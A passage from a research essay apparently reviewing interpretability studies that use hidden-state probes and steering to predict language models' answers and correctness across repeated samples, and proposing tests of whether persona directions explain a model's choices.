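Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined forking paths analysis with probes and steering. They asked Llama-3.2 3B, a small open model, to reason step by step. For the steering experiment, they chose four questions that the model answered inconsistently, giving its most common answer in only four to six of ten samples. The questions came from collections of school mathematics, algebra and graduate science.

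For a given question and answer A, Zur and colleagues sampled 500 responses that ended in A and 500 that ended in something else. They took the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at each token position and kept the direction that best classified new responses. In their main example, the best direction came from token 200 and was right about 80 per cent of the time. It distinguished between responses to the same prompt, but they note that the answer had probably already appeared in the text by token 200.

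In that example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10 per cent profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25.00, so the correct answer is a 3 per cent profit. At token 114 the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss", and the distribution shifted abruptly from a 3 per cent profit to a 3 per cent loss.

The researchers then steered the model towards the correct answer, starting at each position in turn, and sampled ten continuations. They measured success as the share that reached the answer minus the share that would have reached it without steering. Success was fairly high until token 114, where it fell almost to zero. Across positions, the correlation between success and the unsteered probability of the correct answer was 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

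Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer. The correlation may have a simpler explanation. If steering always adds 2 to the log-odds of an answer, it raises a probability of 50 per cent to 88 per cent, but a probability of 1 per cent only to 7 per cent. The gain would then be small once the model had committed to a different answer, even if steering had the same effect on the network throughout.

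For the probing experiment, they used ten algebra questions and one response to each. A linear probe read Llama's hidden state at a token and predicted o_t, the whole distribution of answers that Llama would go on to give. They scored the prediction q by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution,

KL = Σ_k o_t(k) · log(o_t(k) / q(k)),

which is zero for a perfect prediction. As a comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B while it read Llama's text. The idea was that both models represent the meaning of the text, but only Llama's states could also reflect how Llama in particular was likely to continue.

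| Predictor | Divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| The most common answer every time | 0.85 |
| Probe on Gemma's hidden states | 0.19 |
| Probe on Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

Llama's advantage is some evidence that its hidden states hold information that is hard to get from the text. But Gemma is a smaller model, and a linear probe on it may miss information that is in the text. The test also used held-out token positions. If these came from the same responses as the training positions, a probe could have done well by identifying which part of a response each token came from, since the distribution changes little between forks. The experiment used only one response per question, so it doesn't show whether the probe could distinguish two responses to the same question.

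Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sampled continuations from many points in wrong answers that Qwen3 models gave to hard mathematics problems. In some of these answers, the chance of reaching the correct solution fell to 10 per cent or less partway through and stayed that low. The researchers trained several probes to find the step where this happened.

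No single probe did better than a rule that used only the length of the answer and guessed a late step. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step failed to beat the rule in any of ten runs. One reason is that the step's definition depends on the whole answer. The text so far does not settle whether the chance of recovery will rise again, so the hidden states at that point need not show it. Predicting whether the final answer was correct was easier. A probe reached an AUC of 0.81, but a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78.

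### Comparing runs of the same question

The AUC of 0.81 pools answers to different problems, so it may partly reflect which problems are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, measured how much this matters for agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks such as fixing software. The pooled AUC is a weighted average,

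AUC_pooled = w · AUC_within + (1 − w) · AUC_cross,

where w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both runs come from the same model and task. In their data w was at most 0.0007. A predictor that knew only how often a model failed at each task had a pooled AUC of 0.945 on one collection of 80,036 runs, and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

Predictors based on an agent's actions did little better within tasks. On the same collection, their AUC was 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. On another collection, of 67,074 runs by a single model, it stayed at about 0.5. The researchers also tried linear probes on the hidden states of two open models that had attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times. They report that the early signal was weak there too. For one of the models, they had enough data to reliably detect an AUC of about 0.55.

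*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) likewise found that predictions of correctness became much less accurate when it compared only answers to the same question. Studies with few samples per question can't make this comparison well. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88 after only 64 tokens, but it sampled three answers per question, and for most questions all three were right or all three were wrong. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that with one attempt per problem, a pooled AUC can't show any information about the attempt itself.

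### Reading correctness after 48 tokens

Kirin (2026) made the comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using hidden states from very early in the answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is *looped*, meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions, using a few given facts and rules to judge whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to each of 599 questions and read the hidden states from three layers on every loop, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the answer.

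The main test excluded responses in which a detector found an answer within those 48 tokens. On new questions, a linear probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, while two measures of the model's confidence in the sampled tokens reached only 0.515. Predictors given the same text had very different scores.

| Predictor | AUC across questions |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the sampled tokens | 0.515 |
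| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.552 |
| Counts of words and character sequences | 0.641 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.770 |

DeBERTa, a language model designed to read text rather than write it, did as well as the probe. Comparing the probe with only the confidence measures or the weaker text-based methods would have made the hidden states appear to have a large advantage. But when Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777.

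Much of the signal across questions could come from question difficulty. In a second set of 1,164 questions, a baseline using token confidence and six facts about the question, including the length of the proof, had an AUC of 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the hidden states alone. Combining them gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement included zero.

To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question. In the second set, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 83 per cent), compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. When Kirin scored all 237 such pairs using probes that were not trained on the question being scored, the figure was 71 per cent. So the first 48 tokens of a run can affect the odds of a correct answer enough for a probe to detect the difference.

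The signal seems to relate to haste. In 78 per cent of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its response than the correct answer did in its own. The probe ranked 76 per cent of these pairs correctly but only 52 per cent of the rest. Text classifiers could detect the same thing. The word-count classifier ranked 76 per cent of all 237 pairs correctly, and DeBERTa matched the probe in a separate comparison. In the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa by about 10 percentage points when Kirin scored all pairs, but there was no clear difference on the 57 held-out pairs.

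Another test in the first set is more relevant to choice splits because it tried to predict which option the model would pick. Kirin trained a probe to do this from the same early hidden states, then applied it to 214 pairs of answers in which both answers responded to the same question but ended in different options. The probe's prediction matched the answer's option 54 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. On wrong answers, it predicted the correct option 70 per cent of the time and the option the model gave only 17 per cent of the time. The early hidden states evidently contained information about the right answer, but the probe could not predict from them which option a particular run would give.

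The result for correctness has not yet held up elsewhere. The probe correctly ranked 53 per cent of same-question pairs on school mathematics problems and 57 per cent on a related Ouro model, and both confidence intervals included 50 per cent. Kirin also tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded. However, these directions didn't come from the probe that read the first 48 tokens.

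### When a signal would be evidence of a persona

Suppose the researcher samples 100 openings from the prompt about geometry and mattresses, stops each before the choice, and finds a probe that predicts the choice with an AUC of 0.80. A persona would be a much better explanation if the probe also predicted the choice better than a strong reader of the openings could, the signal carried over to unrelated choices, and it lay along a persona direction she had built from other data.

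The reader of the text should be a capable language model that she has fine-tuned for the task, and preferably more than one, since Kirin's two gave such different results. She can also sample many continuations of each opening to estimate p_t, which limits how well any predictor can do. A probe that beats the readers has found something not obvious from the wording. That something could still be preparation to write a particular letter, so this result would not be enough on its own.

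A tie would not rule out a persona either. If some openings sound as if a copywriter wrote them, any good reader will notice. The evidence for a persona would then be in the text, and the hidden states would add nothing to it.

To test whether a persona affects unrelated choices, the researcher should start separate branches from each opening, because a second choice in the same transcript may agree with the first only for consistency. One branch offers the proof and the advertisement, and another offers a choice between correcting a pupil's essay and naming a new soft drink. Neither branch contains the other's answer. If some openings suggest the teacher more strongly than others, those openings should raise the share of teaching choices in both branches.

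If the model mixes two fixed personas, the shares in the two branches should change in a fixed ratio, as in the steering test. Here, natural differences between openings replace the steering. An opening's content could also influence both choices directly, so the branches should include choices unrelated to its subject.

The same test could apply to Kirin's result. If a hasty character explains why some runs rush to a wrong answer, the openings that lead to rushed logic should also lead to careless work on a different task. If they don't, the haste may only be a feature of how the model solves this type of logic question.

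*An independent persona direction.* A probe trained on the choices will use whatever predicts them. Gilg and colleagues found that many directions can predict preferences. They removed preference directions from the hidden states one at a time, starting with the best, and new probes still predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well as before. Predictions for unfamiliar topics collapsed after the first removal. Success on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents.

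*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds a direction from the difference between contrasting roles, such as deceptive and honest ones, and scores new samples by their projection on it. This avoids fitting the direction to the outcome. The researcher could build a direction from teacher and copywriter roles in the same way, using responses to other questions, and then score her 100 openings.

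Since this direction needs no training on the choices, she could use all 100 runs as test data. Even so, 100 runs may be too few. If a direction is unrelated to the choice, its AUC over 70 A runs and 30 B runs still varies around 0.5, with a standard deviation of

√((70 + 30 + 1) / (12 × 70 × 30)) ≈ 0.063.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues require an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. By that standard, she could detect an AUC of about 0.68 or higher. With 1,000 runs split in the same proportions, she could detect an AUC as low as 0.56.

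She should also try random directions as a control. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues built persona vectors for eight problem-solving roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and projected the hidden states of four open models onto these vectors at every token. Features of the projections predicted whether a model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. But projections onto random directions predicted this almost as well, so Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the signal can't be attributed to the meaning of the personas.

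The eight vectors overlapped so much that they covered the equivalent of only two to four independent directions, and a similar number of random directions may capture about as much of the relevant variation. Their roles, such as planning, exploring and verifying, are stages of work that a single careful assistant can do, rather than characters with different preferences. The predictions compared answers to different questions and used features from the whole response, including its last token, so they don't show that an outcome was predictable early in a run.

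### How the studies compare

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied persona directions to repeated samples of one choice prompt. The original forking paths analysis did not use hidden states. The table compares the studies that did.

| Study | Does the main test compare runs of one prompt? | Do hidden states beat a strong reader of the text? | Does the signal predict unrelated choices? | Does it use an independent persona direction? |
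|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zur and colleagues | No, it compares positions within a response | They beat a linear probe on a smaller model | Not tested | No |
| Subhnil and colleagues | No, it compares different problems or finds a step within one answer | They slightly beat eleven text features | Not tested | No |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | Yes | Little early signal to compare | Not tested | No |
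| Kirin | Yes, in the same-question test | No clear lead over the best reader | Not tested | No |
| Herrmann and colleagues | No, it compares different questions | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, but for stages of problem solving |

Zur and colleagues built their steering directions from 500 responses that ended in a given answer and 500 that did not, all to the same question. These samples are close to what such a study would need. A researcher could project the hidden states of these responses onto a persona direction at every token and see when, if ever, the two groups separate. However, the question was about the profit on a book, and two personas have little reason to disagree about that. A better test would be a choice between tasks where a teacher and a copywriter would want different things.
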